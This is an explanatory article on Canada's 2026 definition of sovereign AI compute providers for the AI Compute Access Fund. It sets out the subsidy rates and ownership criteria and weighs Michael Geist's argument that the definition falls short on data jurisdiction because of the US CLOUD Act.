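# Michael Geist's criticism of Canada's definition of sovereign AI compute

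## Canada's effort to secure AI computing under its own control

Sovereign compute is AI computing power that a country keeps under its own control. Canada has put public money into it since December 2024, and in late November 2026 the federal government gave its clearest definition so far of which suppliers qualify. The definition affects how much of AI companies' computing bills the government will pay. In *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, published on 1 December, Geist (2026) argued that the definition is strongest on technology and operations but falls short on data, because a foreign court may still be able to order a Canadian-owned supplier to hand over what it stores.

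Michael Geist is a law professor at the University of Ottawa, where he holds the Canada Research Chair in Internet and E-commerce Law. He also writes and podcasts about Canadian policy on privacy, copyright and the internet. A year before Canada's definition of sovereign AI compute, Geist (2025) had already called it "misplaced" to treat infrastructure spending as the key to digital sovereignty.

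### Why AI companies rent their computing

Compute is industry shorthand for the processing power needed to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres that supply electricity and cooling. Training a model means feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting it until its answers improve, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks if the model is big. Running the finished model for customers takes more chips for as long as the product is on sale.

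Few young companies can buy all that, so they rent from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and sells computing time over the internet. A firm can rent many chips for a training run and then give them back, while the provider bears the risk of the hardware becoming outdated. Renting is still expensive. Compute is "the costliest component in the AI innovation value chain", according to the Government of Canada's *AI Compute Access Fund* page.

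Rented AI computing in Canada usually belongs to a foreign company. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the federal government released in June 2026, acknowledges that the country's AI data centres and cloud services are "largely foreign-owned and controlled". The biggest sellers are the American "hyperscalers", companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run cloud data centres on a vast scale. A foreign provider can sell through a subsidiary registered in Canada and keep its customers' data in the country, but those customers still depend on a firm that takes direction from a foreign head office, which has to obey its own government.

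### The 2024 strategy and its subsidy

On 5 December 2024 François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, worth up to C$2 billion. Under the plan in the Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024), up to C$700 million would help companies build or expand data centres. Up to C$1 billion would go to public computing infrastructure, including a supercomputer, and the remaining C$300 million to the AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of the computing costs of small and medium-sized AI companies.

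The strategy had "sovereign" in its name from the start, but at this stage the government justified it more by cost and scarcity than by concern about foreign control. In a consultation in the summer of 2024, businesses and researchers had complained that compute was expensive and in short supply in Canada. The government also said on its *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* page that the spending would help safeguard Canadian data and intellectual property.

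The access fund followed the same priorities. When the Government of Canada (2025) launched it on 7 March 2025, Champagne argued that it would let smaller firms "compete on a more level playing field with larger companies". Applications opened on 25 June (Government of Canada, 2025) and closed on 31 July. For-profit companies registered in Canada with fewer than 500 employees could claim on computing costs of between $100,000 and $5 million over up to three years. The government would cover two-thirds of the cost of Canadian cloud services and half the cost of non-Canadian ones. This was a fairly mild preference for Canadian services, and one of the fund's stated objectives was to support the use of "a diverse range of external compute suppliers". In May 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) announced support for 44 projects, worth $66 million of the $300 million.

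### A Canadian AI company in an American data centre

The first investment started an argument about the strategy's name. On 6 December 2024, the day after the launch, then finance minister Chrystia Freeland announced up to $240 million for Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses. This was about a third of the strategy's $700 million for data centres. According to the Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024), the contribution would help Cohere raise private capital and give its unnamed "strategic partners" a reason to build a new data centre in Canada.

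The partner was CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Cohere confirmed this to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, in *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*. The Government of Canada has since described Cohere, on its *Strategic Response Fund* page, as the anchor tenant of a facility in Cambridge, Ontario, "built and operated by CoreWeave". An anchor tenant is a customer whose large early commitment makes a building worth financing. So the federal contribution went to a Canadian company, which would use it towards a $725-million project to buy computing from an American one.

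BetaKit reported that some Canadian data-centre operators criticised the government for financing a project led by CoreWeave. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, answered that Cohere had picked CoreWeave through a competitive process. Shannon (2026) gives a harsher account in *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty*, a post on a blog that campaigns against data-centre projects in Alberta. He argues that the $240 million ultimately goes to CoreWeave and cites an internal government document suggesting that CoreWeave won the role because it had "first access" to the newest chips from Nvidia, the dominant American maker of GPUs. If he reads the document correctly, Cohere's choice is easier to understand, because a Canadian operator without those chips could not have given Cohere what it needed to train competitive models.

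Cohere and the government had a case for calling the project a gain in sovereignty, because the machines are in Canada and other Canadian companies were to have access to them. When the Government of Canada (2025) finalised the funding that March, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the project would "help address data sovereignty needs", above all for companies in heavily regulated industries. The government expects the project to reduce "reliance on foreign infrastructure", which holds if the phrase means machines in another country but not if it means machines that a foreign company runs.

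### Location, ownership and jurisdiction

Much of the disagreement over Cambridge comes from using one word, "Canadian", for separate facts about a data centre.

One is location. Data on a server in Ontario has Canadian data residency, which means only that it is physically stored in Canada. Residency is easy to check and to write into a contract, and it protects a customer against some risks, such as foreign police arriving with a warrant to seize the machine.

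Ownership concerns who controls the company that runs the server. Even with a data centre in Canada, CoreWeave's owners and managers can still decide what to charge, whom to serve and whether to stay in the country.

Jurisdiction is the power of a country's courts and authorities to issue binding orders. Canadian courts have jurisdiction over the Cambridge facility because it is in Canada, but CoreWeave is an American company and so is subject to American courts. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data that it controls wherever it stores the data. Courts in both countries can therefore have the power to give orders about the same file. The file would be under Canada's exclusive jurisdiction only if no foreign court had that power.

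Any combination of these facts is possible. Moving data from Virginia to Ontario changes its residency, but the same company may still hold it and have the same duties to a US court. Replacing an American provider with a Canadian-owned one changes the ownership and often puts the data beyond the reach of US law, but a Canadian-owned provider with offices, staff or customers in the United States may still be subject to that law. Geist's criticism is about Canadian-owned providers with such ties.

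### From cost to control

Between 2024 and 2026, the United States and Canada entered a trade war, and Canadian ministers began to talk about American technology as something Washington could use against Canada. Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that countries should not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". David Lametti, a former justice minister who is now Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, said more bluntly in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* that Canada does not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border".

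The government made this policy in AI for All, its national strategy. It released the strategy on 4 June 2026, according to *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The government wrote that Canadian researchers train their models on foreign cloud platforms, Canadian companies store sensitive data in foreign jurisdictions, and government operations rely on infrastructure that Canada does not own. In response, it said that the underlying infrastructure must operate "under Canadian control and Canadian law" and must not depend on platforms that a foreign government can cause to be restricted or withdrawn.

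That same month, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, cut access to AI models over a US "national security" order, according to a headline in Digital Journal (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations article calls this the "Mythos kill-switch" moment, after one of the models. Geist also discussed the cutoff, writing that Canadians had worried about who controls their infrastructure and who uses their data, and had lost sight of the risk that the country could be shut out of the most capable models. A Canadian-owned data centre does little to reduce that risk, because it provides the hardware to run a model but not the model itself.

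The government acknowledged limits to its promise of Canadian control and Canadian law. It estimated the country's commercial need at 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030 (the industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw) and expected hyperscalers to supply much of it. It would still welcome foreign investment that brought clear benefits. For the sovereign part, it was finalising partnerships whose members had proposed 850 megawatts by 2030, about 15 per cent of the estimated need, with room to grow to 2.3 gigawatts. The government called this approach "build-partner-buy", meaning that it would build key capabilities at home where possible and otherwise work with trusted allies or buy what is on the market.

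Cost is the main reason for that restraint. Compute that Canada owns is harder for a foreign government to restrict, but it is likely to be smaller and more expensive than what the hyperscalers rent out, and money spent on it cannot go towards helping businesses adopt AI. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares the strategy's $2 billion with the $13 billion that Meta has committed to a single data centre in Alberta. Some Canadian specialists doubt that ownership should be the goal. *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* (Lowey, 2026) reported in August on a webinar where technology and policy experts said that Canada could address its concerns without building and owning all the technology. They pointed out that France and Germany use American data centres, cloud services and models under local rules meant to preserve control.

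The Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, is titled *Masters of our destiny*. In the department's *Budget in brief* (2026), the government wrote that the relationships behind Canada's prosperity "can no longer be taken as a given". The government pledged in the budget to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign compute. Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity today, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate that Scott (2026) cites in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*.

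The pledge is meant to address a financing problem. Before building, a developer has to show lenders that customers have committed to buy the computing. Developers sell to large foreign firms because those firms have the credit to sign such commitments and most young Canadian companies do not. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," Ali Asaria of the startup Transformer Lab told Scott. The government proposes to use backstops (guarantees to cover a shortfall) and offtake agreements (promises to buy output in advance). It appears to plan to pool the demand of many small companies and guarantee payment for what they reserve, though the details are unsettled. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the 2024 strategy, thought 500 megawatts was a reasonable target because it is a lot now, though perhaps a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

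A provider could satisfy "Canadian control and Canadian law" in several ways, and the phrase does not settle whether other countries' laws may also apply to the data. Officials deciding whose computing to subsidise needed a definition they could check against a company's documents. On 26 November Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, announced higher subsidies for companies that buy from Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled providers, under an access fund now worth $1 billion. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* that the government, along with the new rules, spelled out what control means for a company that supplies computing power.

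## What the government now counts as sovereign compute, and why

The definition comes from an updated guide for applicants to the AI Compute Access Fund, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) runs. It applies to the company supplying the computing, not the one applying for the subsidy. To count as a sovereign compute provider, a supplier must be incorporated in Canada, run its machines there, and store and process data there. It must also have "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", as Geist quotes from the guide. Its customers can claim up to 80 per cent of their eligible computing costs, compared with up to 50 per cent for customers of a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary.

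Only the condition on ownership and decision-making is new. ISED's *Program Guide* (2025), which governed the fund's first round of applications, already included the other conditions in some form.

### The four criteria

The requirement to incorporate in Canada excludes foreign firms that sell computing to Canadians from abroad without a Canadian company. It excludes few others, because any multinational can register a Canadian subsidiary. It mainly helps administration by giving officials a company under Canadian law to deal with.

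"Ultimate Canadian ownership" excludes far more. A Toronto subsidiary with a Canadian president and an all-Canadian staff still has an American ultimate owner if a Seattle company owns its shares. The Canadian subsidiaries of Amazon, Microsoft and Google therefore get the lower rate, as does CoreWeave, which runs the Cambridge data centre.

Ownership is easy to judge when one parent holds all the shares, but young cloud companies tend to have several investors, some of them foreign. If Canadian founders hold 40 per cent of a provider and six American funds hold 10 per cent each, no single foreign company controls it, yet Americans own most of it. The phrase "ultimate Canadian ownership" doesn't specify what percentage must be Canadian. ISED did set a threshold elsewhere in the 2025 guide, where it let unincorporated Indigenous businesses apply for the subsidy if Indigenous people or organisations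 owned and controlled at least 51 per cent.

Decision-making authority is harder to pin down than ownership, and Geist notes that the standards for it "remain undefined". It might mean a Canadian majority on the board, a head office in Canada or senior managers who live there. These can point in different directions, and a foreign investor with a small stake may have negotiated a veto over the budget or over a sale of the company. Ottawa does have precedents to draw on. Telecommunications companies have long had to satisfy Canadian ownership and control rules, and airlines face restrictions too, according to Unpublished's *Why Does Ottawa Keep Funding Fake Canadian Companies?*

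The condition on infrastructure excludes a Canadian-owned company that rents out machines in Iceland or Texas. In 2025 ISED wanted everything used to provide the service to be "hosted exclusively in Canada". The newer, shorter wording makes it less clear whether a Canadian provider with data centres on both sides of the border would qualify for the machines it runs in Ontario or not qualify at all. The word "operate" suggests that a provider can lease its building or its chips. None of the four conditions concerns who made the equipment, so a data centre that uses Nvidia GPUs can still count as sovereign.

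The requirement to process and store data in Canada overlaps with the infrastructure requirement, but it excludes some additional providers. For example, a company that runs its main site in Quebec but keeps backups in New York and sends overflow work to American machines would have infrastructure in Canada but fail the data requirement. A customer's training data and finished model presumably count as data. It is less clear whether the provider's account records and usage logs do, or whether an engineer who logs in from abroad to fix a fault is processing data outside Canada. The requirement also covers only data residency. Geist thinks the definition falls short on jurisdiction, which this requirement does not address.

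Under the 2025 guide, the customer had to submit documents showing that its supplier met the criteria. That was manageable when the criteria were about registration and the address of a data centre. If ISED has kept this arrangement, a startup will now need evidence from its cloud provider about shareholders and voting rights, which a private company may be reluctant to share.

The customer faces no comparable test. *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Nichols, 2026) lists the current conditions for applicants. The rules on registration and size have not changed. Applicants must also earn revenue or have raised Series A financing (usually a startup's first large round of venture capital), be developing AI products or services, and have a plan to sell them and an agreement with a compute supplier. None of these conditions is about ownership, so a startup owned mostly by American investors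 can apparently claim the sovereign rate if it buys from a Canadian-owned cloud.

### What changed from 2025

In section 1.4.5 of the June 2025 guide, ISED defined a "Canadian AI compute service provider" as a company incorporated in Canada that ran physical data centres there. ISED added in a note that multinationals with Canadian registered entities "will be considered domestic" if they confirmed that the infrastructure and data stayed in the country. Their customers could claim 67 per cent, the same as customers of Canadian-owned providers.

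The 50 per cent rate existed then too, but it applied to computing done outside Canada, and ISED planned to stop paying it after 31 March 2027. A company that used machines both inside and outside Canada would claim its costs in each place at that place's rate. A supplier's home country mattered only if it was under Canadian sanctions or raised national security concerns. ISED would not pay for computing from a provider with its headquarters or operations in such a country.

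The 2025 rules rewarded customers for using machines in Canada, while the 2026 rules reward them for using a Canadian company's machines in Canada. The table shows the maximum subsidy under each version and what a customer would pay on a $1 million bill.

| Where the computing comes from | 2025 guide | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned provider, in Canada | 67%; customer pays $330,000 | 80%; customer pays $200,000 |
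| Foreign company's Canadian subsidiary, in Canada | 67%; customer pays $330,000 | 50%; customer pays $500,000 |
| Machines outside Canada | 50% until 31 March 2027; customer pays $500,000 | Apparently nothing; customer pays $1 million |

The last entry is uncertain because *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026) describes the 50 per cent rate as open to customers of "other eligible Canadian-based providers". That would exclude machines abroad, which would fit ISED's earlier plan to stop paying for them.

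Under the change, applicants who rent from a Canadian-owned cloud pay about 40 per cent less than they did at the old rate, while those who rent the same machines in an American company's Montreal data centre pay about 50 per cent more.

### How much more a sovereign provider can charge

A customer who claims the full subsidy pays 20 per cent of a sovereign provider's bill or 50 per cent of a foreign subsidiary's, so a sovereign provider can charge up to 2.5 times as much before the customer pays more. For example, the customer pays $500,000 whether a subsidiary charges $1 million for a job or a sovereign provider charges $2.5 million. Under the 2025 rules, a Canadian-owned provider that charged even slightly more than a hyperscaler's subsidiary would have cost the customer more.

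At the break-even price, Ottawa would pay $2 million towards the sovereign provider's bill and $500,000 towards the subsidiary's, or four times as much for the same amount of computing. Nobody has reported a Canadian provider charging close to the break-even price. But a customer who pays only a fifth of the bill has less reason to bargain, so holding prices down will depend more on competition between sovereign providers.

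The fund's $5-million limit shrinks the advantage for larger jobs. It takes effect once the foreign alternative costs more than $2 million, because a sovereign provider charging a 150 per cent premium would then bill more than $5 million. If a foreign subsidiary would charge $4 million, for example, the fund covers half and the customer pays $2 million. The fund would contribute at most $4 million to a sovereign provider's bill (80 per cent of $5 million), so that provider could charge $6 million before the customer was worse off, a premium of 50 per cent instead of 150 per cent.

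Under the 2025 guide, ISED also reimbursed customers only after they had paid their suppliers. If that still holds, a startup that chose the $2.5 million offer over the $1 million one would have to find an extra $1.5 million and wait to get it back. ISED could make its contribution repayable if a project did not show strong benefits to Canada, and a company that expects to repay the money has a reason to choose the cheaper supplier.

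The 2.5 figure is best read as an upper limit, but the effect is still strong at smaller premiums. If a Canadian-owned provider charged 30 per cent more than a hyperscaler, or $1.3 million for the $1-million job, a fully subsidised customer would pay $260,000, a little over half of what they would pay the hyperscaler.

### Awards so far and the current call

Probably no company has received the new rates yet. Solomon announced more than $52 million for 45 companies on 26 November, along with the new rules, but *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026) reported that these awards came from the fund's first phase. Nichols names three of the recipients: Solink, a surveillance technology company in Ottawa; myStoria, a virtual healthcare platform in Kitchener; and Ultimarii, which makes AI for regulatory work in Calgary. Including the 44 projects from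 May, the fund has committed more than $118 million to 89 companies.

That comes to about $1.3 million per company. If each received the full rate under the 2025 rules, the average recipient was planning to buy between $2 million and $2.7 million of computing, depending on where the machines were. A parliamentary committee heard in December 2025 that the fund had drawn more than 1,300 applications (House of Commons, 2025), so fewer than 7 per cent have led to an award.

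More than $880 million of the $1 billion is still available, and Faisal says the programme runs until 31 March 2030. The first call under the new rules is for health and life sciences projects, including work to improve patient outcomes and the health system's performance. Companies have until 17 December 2026 to submit a statement of interest, and those ISED invites must submit full proposals by 4 January 2027.

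That timetable limits the higher rate's effect at first. Applicants need an agreement with a compute supplier, and they had three weeks between the announcement and the first deadline. Some may be able to arrange a contract in that time, but few can move their AI work to a new cloud. Much of the extra subsidy in this round is likely to go to companies that had already chosen a Canadian-owned provider. Later calls, for sectors the government has yet to announce, will better show whether the 80 per cent rate persuades companies to switch.

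### The government's case

In the announcement Stan reported, Solomon said that "Canadian ideas need Canadian computing power". His main argument, made in a statement that Nichols quotes, is that steering companies towards Canadian providers would help bring in the customers that investors want to see before they pay for infrastructure "owned, operated, and governed in Canada".

The new rates address a weakness in the earlier policy. Canadian developers lack the committed customers that lenders want, and the 2025 subsidy did not specifically direct customers to them. A startup could use its 67 per cent subsidy at an American hyperscaler's Canadian subsidiary, and many had good reasons to, such as familiar software or better access to chips. Public money would then have increased demand for foreign clouds. Under the new rates, a Canadian-owned provider can charge somewhat more than a hyperscaler,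 as smaller companies often do, and still win the contract.

If the remaining $880 million all went to customers of sovereign providers at the full 80 per cent rate, it would support $1.1 billion of purchases by 2030, enough to matter to a small industry. But each purchase would be $5 million or less and come from a young company with a short credit history, so a lender may value them less than one long contract with a big foreign firm. The subsidy will help more with financing if the government also pools small customers' demand, as it appears to plan.

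Timing is a further difficulty, because new data centres take years to build and capacity is already scarce. Until new capacity opens, extra spending on the same sovereign machines could mostly raise what providers charge. The higher revenue would help providers expand, but customers would benefit less than the subsidy rates suggest. The Government of Canada said in May that for many small companies the cost of compute "remains a major barrier to growth", and an 80 per cent subsidy on an inflated price may help them no more than a 67 per cent subsidy on the old one.

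The government also defends the definition on the grounds that, as ISED spokesperson Leela Polushin told McIntyre, it has "established clear criteria for sovereign compute." The criteria are clearer than a promise of "Canadian control and Canadian law." In most cases, a provider can tell from the four conditions whether it qualifies. They exclude American subsidiaries and admit companies that Canadians own outright and that operate only in Canada. Providers with mixed ownership are harder to classify, and they may become more common if the policy succeeds, because building data centres takes more capital than many Canadian founders can raise at home.

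Polushin also said that the definition applies strictly to this subsidy, and it is easier to defend on those terms than as a general account of sovereignty. It determines how much help a company gets with its bill, but the company can still buy from any provider. An applicant that needs a hyperscaler's services can still have half its costs covered. If ISED's definition is slightly wrong, some firms will get too much or too little money, but none will lose access to computing.

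She added that "the principle is consistent" and that Canada must keep "control over the capabilities and decisions that are critical to our national interests". ISED's other programmes provide some support for this. The law firm Torys (2026) describes the department's AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program as a plan for a supercomputing system and a national service to support its users. In the *Program guide*, ISED asks for a "Canadian-located, Canadian-governed system" that keeps data residency, operational control and decision-making authority in Canada. The access fund's criteria address much the same points. But the more consistent the principle is, the weaker the defence that the definition is only for one subsidy, because other departments will be tempted to copy wording that ISED has already tried out.

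### Whether the definition should cover federal contracts

Vass Bednar, managing director of the Canadian Shield Institute, described the government's criteria to McIntyre as "the clearest definition we've seen." The institute, a think tank that campaigns for a stricter idea of what makes a company Canadian, wants Ottawa to apply similar criteria to federal contracts more broadly, so that public money meant for Canadian business does not go to foreign firms.

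Federal purchasing currently follows a much looser rule. According to the law firm Cassels, the government's Buy Canadian policy defines a Canadian supplier as one that has a permanent place of business in Canada, files taxes there, keeps a registered address, and has employees or does day-to-day business in the country. The supplier also must not subcontract so much to non-Canadian suppliers that its Canadian activity becomes minimal. The public works department told a Senate committee that the policy "does not establish a share ownership threshold," as quoted in the Western Standard.

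The Logic reported that many foreign firms, including American hyperscalers, can therefore qualify as Canadian suppliers. The same subsidiary of an American cloud company could count as Canadian when a federal department buys from it and as foreign when a startup asks for help paying its bill. If anything, one would expect the stricter rule to apply to the department, which may be storing citizens' records.

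Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for procurement, defended the looser rule as "striking a balance" between attracting foreign investment and emphasising Canadian content in specific procurements. He has a point, because a department that had to favour Canadian-owned suppliers for everything it bought would sometimes pay more or get a worse product, and doing so for office furniture would seem to add little to sovereignty. The institute's case is much stronger for cloud services that hold sensitive data, and Ottawa could adopt the stricter test for those services without applying it to everything it buys.

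The government would first need to settle how to treat mixed ownership. The Canadian Shield Institute's *Budget 2026 says “sovereign” 114 times* (2026) proposes that a company is Canadian if it has its headquarters in Canada and is not under the majority control of a foreign parent or government. It applies this test to Tenstorrent, an AI chip designer that started in Toronto and later moved its headquarters to Silicon Valley. Tenstorrent fails on headquarters but passes on control because, as far as the institute can tell, no foreign parent owns a majority of it.

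The institute's test is more precise than ISED's phrase and in one respect more lenient. The provider with six American funds among its shareholders would pass if it kept its head office in Canada, since none of the funds is a parent with majority control. It might fail under "ultimate Canadian ownership" because Americans hold 60 per cent of the shares. ISED can decide such a case as it comes up when only a single startup's computing bill is involved. But a company bidding for a large federal contract would want to know beforehand whether it qualified, and a losing competitor would have reason to challenge the decision.

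## Geist's argument that the definition falls short on data

ISED's definition would be easier to apply if ISED settled how much of a provider Canadians must own, but Geist's objection would still apply to a provider owned entirely by Canadians. In his post of 1 December 2026, Geist writes that the four conditions sound extensive, but that the definition "falls short of the standard the government sets for itself". He checks the definition against three kinds of digital sovereignty listed in a government document, and finds that it does fairly well on two but falls short on data.

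### The briefing note and its three branches

The list comes from the *Question Period Note* (2026) of Shared Services Canada, the department that runs data centres and networks for the rest of the federal government. The note, dated 9 February, was for the department's minister, Joël Lightbound. Such notes give ministers facts and suggested answers for questions in Parliament. They summarise policy but don't set rules.

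The department defines digital sovereignty as the federal government's ability to exercise autonomy over its own digital assets and services, wherever the technology comes from. It then lists three branches:

- Data sovereignty means that data is handled as national law requires and "remains under the jurisdiction and control of the country".
- Operational sovereignty means staying in charge of the way digital services are rolled out and "preventing reliance on, or interference from, foreign entities".
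- Technological sovereignty means being able to make independent decisions about technology without depending too much on "monopolistic or foreign controlled vendors".

Most of the note is about how the department manages government data. The department hosts that data in several ways, ranging from government-owned data centres, which it labels "maximum sovereignty", to public clouds, which give it less control but are easier to expand. For sensitive information, it expects departments to favour facilities in Canada or Canadian government premises abroad. It has also started to buy what it calls Sovereign Canadian Cloud services, giving priority to Canadian-owned and controlled providers, and plans a Canadian-made AI platform for use across government.

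Geist introduces the note as the government's approach to "its own data and services", so none of this is about startups renting GPUs.

### Technology and operations

Geist thinks the ISED programme is strongest on technological and operational sovereignty. He credits its strength on technology to the higher subsidy for customers of Canadian providers. If the subsidy attracts investment as the government hopes, AI companies will have more suppliers and depend less on the three or four American firms that dominate the market.

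He adds a large qualification in parentheses, that reliance on foreign chips, software and AI models is "largely unavoidable". ISED's conditions allow for American chips and software, and a Canadian provider would struggle to stay in business without them. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how federal departments operate, raised the same problem in the Government of Canada's framework, *Digital Sovereignty*. It noted that many Canadian suppliers depend on global supply chains, and that export controls or sanctions can affect access to software, updates and technical support. ISED's definition reduces dependence on foreign cloud companies but does little about the foreign chips and software that those companies and their Canadian rivals use.

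Geist considers the operations branch "at least partially addressed" by the requirement for Canadian decision-making authority. If a provider's final decisions rest with Canadians, a foreign parent company cannot order it to drop a customer, change its terms or shut down a service. ISED has not defined the standards for this requirement.

"Partially" also seems right for another reason. Geist describes the operational branch as a matter of who runs services and whether foreign entities can interfere, but Shared Services Canada also mentions reliance on foreign entities. A Canadian provider could have full decision-making authority and still rely every day on an American firm's engineers to keep its systems working.

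### The argument about data

Geist calls data sovereignty "more complicated" and says that many people regard it as central to the whole question. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. A provider that meets ISED's definition is Canadian-owned and keeps data in Canada, so Canadian law applies to the data and Canadian courts can make orders about it.
2. More than one country can assert jurisdiction over the same data.
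3. Whether the CLOUD Act applies depends on a company's links to the United States and on its possession, custody or control of the records, and not on who owns it.
4. Some Canadian-owned companies have links of that kind.
5. A provider can therefore meet all four of ISED's conditions and still face a US order to hand over a customer's data.
6. Full data sovereignty requires that foreign courts lack this power.
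7. So the definition does not secure full data sovereignty.

Most of these steps are claims about law or about particular companies. The claim that full data sovereignty excludes foreign courts depends instead on what one thinks sovereignty is for, so a defender of ISED could reject that claim while accepting the others.

Canadian companies with American ties are easy to find. For example, according to the Balsillie Papers (2026), a Canadian policy series, the country's largest telecommunications company, BCE, is "almost certainly subject to CLOUD Act compulsion" because it bought the American internet provider Ziply Fiber in August 2025. Geist points out that the problem extends beyond American law. His earlier column, *The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty*, mentions a Canadian court order for data held by a French cloud company.

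Geist's argument that sovereign providers are exposed to foreign orders applies to only some of them. Customers of a Canadian-owned company with no business abroad also get the 80 per cent rate, and an American court would have little basis for ordering such a company to do anything. ISED also pays less towards services from the Canadian subsidiaries of American companies, the suppliers most obviously within reach of American law. On this point the new definition improves on the 2025 rules.

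What remains is a group in the middle, which the table compares with the other two.

| Provider storing data in Canada | Maximum subsidy | Can Canadian courts make orders about the data? | Could a US court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned, with no US business | 80% | Yes | Probably not |
| Canadian-owned, with large US operations | 80% | Yes | Probably |
| Canadian subsidiary of a US company | 50% | Yes | Probably, through the parent |

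In terms of jurisdiction, a Canadian-owned provider with large American operations looks more like an American subsidiary than a purely domestic firm. ISED nonetheless gives its customers the same rate as customers of a domestic firm. Under this definition, the fund therefore doesn't reward providers for staying out of the United States, even though expanding there could make their customers' data easier for an American court to obtain.

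### Which standard the definition fails

Geist begins by saying that the definition falls short of the government's own standard. On data, though, he concedes that it "arguably meets the standard as Shared Services describes it", because the data is subject to Canadian law and within the reach of Canadian courts. If that is right, the briefing note cannot be the standard that the definition fails.

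Geist may be conceding too much. If "under the jurisdiction and control of the country" means only that Canadian courts have power over the data, then an American company's data centre in Montreal qualifies too, as does practically every other server on Canadian soil, and data sovereignty becomes almost the same thing as data residency. But "control" seems to mean more than that, since Canada can hardly be said to control a file if an American court can order someone to produce a copy of it.

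On the other hand, there is a hint elsewhere in the note that its drafters had the weaker meaning in mind. Shared Services Canada writes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, "posing challenges to operational and technological sovereignty", but doesn't mention data sovereignty. If the drafters had thought that foreign court orders threatened data sovereignty, they would probably have included it there.

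Other government wording is stricter. *Digital sovereignty* (Government of Canada, 2026), a public web page dated 31 March 2026, says that Canadians' information is handled under Canadian laws, "not rules set in another country". A Canadian-owned provider that obeys an American order is following rules set in another country, so the definition would not guarantee what the page describes. The page is a short explanation for the general public, which makes it weak evidence of policy. But two lawyers at the firm Osler share Geist's idea that sovereignty means exclusive authority. *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* (Fekete and Salloum, 2025) describes data sovereignty as ensuring that Canadian courts have "exclusive authority" over data within the country.

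Geist relies mainly on the Treasury Board framework, which came out on 31 October 2025, as Osman (2025) reported in *New federal white paper aims to define digital sovereignty*. The Treasury Board reasons, much as Geist does, that several countries' laws can apply to one service at the same time, and that most countries, including Canada, let their authorities request information from organisations within their borders. A company that supplies the Canadian government and also operates abroad must follow the law in each country where it operates, even where those laws conflict.

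The Treasury Board warned that neither hiring a Canadian company nor keeping data in Canada is sure to put the data "outside the jurisdiction of foreign courts". It wrote that the government can fully maintain legal control only when it delivers the service itself or works with providers that "operate entirely under Canadian jurisdiction".

A startup that rents from a private cloud isn't using a government-run service, so it would have full legal control only if the provider operated entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. ISED's definition doesn't ensure this, because it sets no condition on a provider's foreign offices, subsidiaries or customers. By the framework's standard, Geist is right that the definition is missing something.

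It is less clear that the framework contains a standard at all. The Treasury Board wrote that it did not intend "to introduce new requirements". It called complete digital sovereignty "impossible" for the government because the digital world is so interconnected, and said that protective measures should be proportionate to operational needs. It also noted that lawful access requests can require a judge's approval, must be limited in scope, and may be open to challenge by the provider. The Government of Canada found no documented case of a foreign government seeking Canadian enterprises' data from their suppliers.

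The framework mostly covers how to manage with less than full legal control. It discusses contract clauses on data access, a wider choice of suppliers, encryption, and plans for restoring services if a supplier cuts them off. Officials can see the safest arrangement in the two situations where the government keeps full control, but the Treasury Board did not require it for every service.

Federal officials took much the same position in a 2018 white paper on data sovereignty and public cloud. It said the Government of Canada would lack full sovereignty over its data as long as its cloud provider was subject to a foreign country's laws. It still argued that departments should use commercial clouds, because the government's own infrastructure was ageing, its security was uneven, and large providers could often do better. The government decided to allow data up to Protected B, a category of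 sensitive but unclassified information, in these clouds and to reduce the risk by encrypting the data and keeping the keys.

The same white paper briefly discusses entrusting data to a domestic company, which is roughly the approach ISED has now taken. At the time, officials knew of only one cloud provider that had tried it. Microsoft had set up a cloud in Germany, and a German telecommunications company controlled access to it. The officials listed as a drawback that no court, to their knowledge, had tested the arrangement. They were at least aware, eight years before ISED's definition, that putting a domestic company in charge might not put data beyond the reach of foreign courts.

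The government has long described full data sovereignty much as Geist does, while accepting less for its own data. ISED's definition falls short of what federal officials say full legal control would take, but they have never made such control a general requirement for their own services, so it is too strong to call it "the standard the government sets for itself."

### Whether a standard for government data applies to a subsidy

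A defender of ISED could also object that the framework is irrelevant to the access fund. The Treasury Board limited it to the government's internal operations and put industry growth, innovation and competitiveness outside its scope. The board also distinguished digital sovereignty from procurement policies that encourage "domestic sourcing or supplier development". The access fund is a grant programme, not a procurement policy, but the new rates are likewise meant to develop domestic suppliers.

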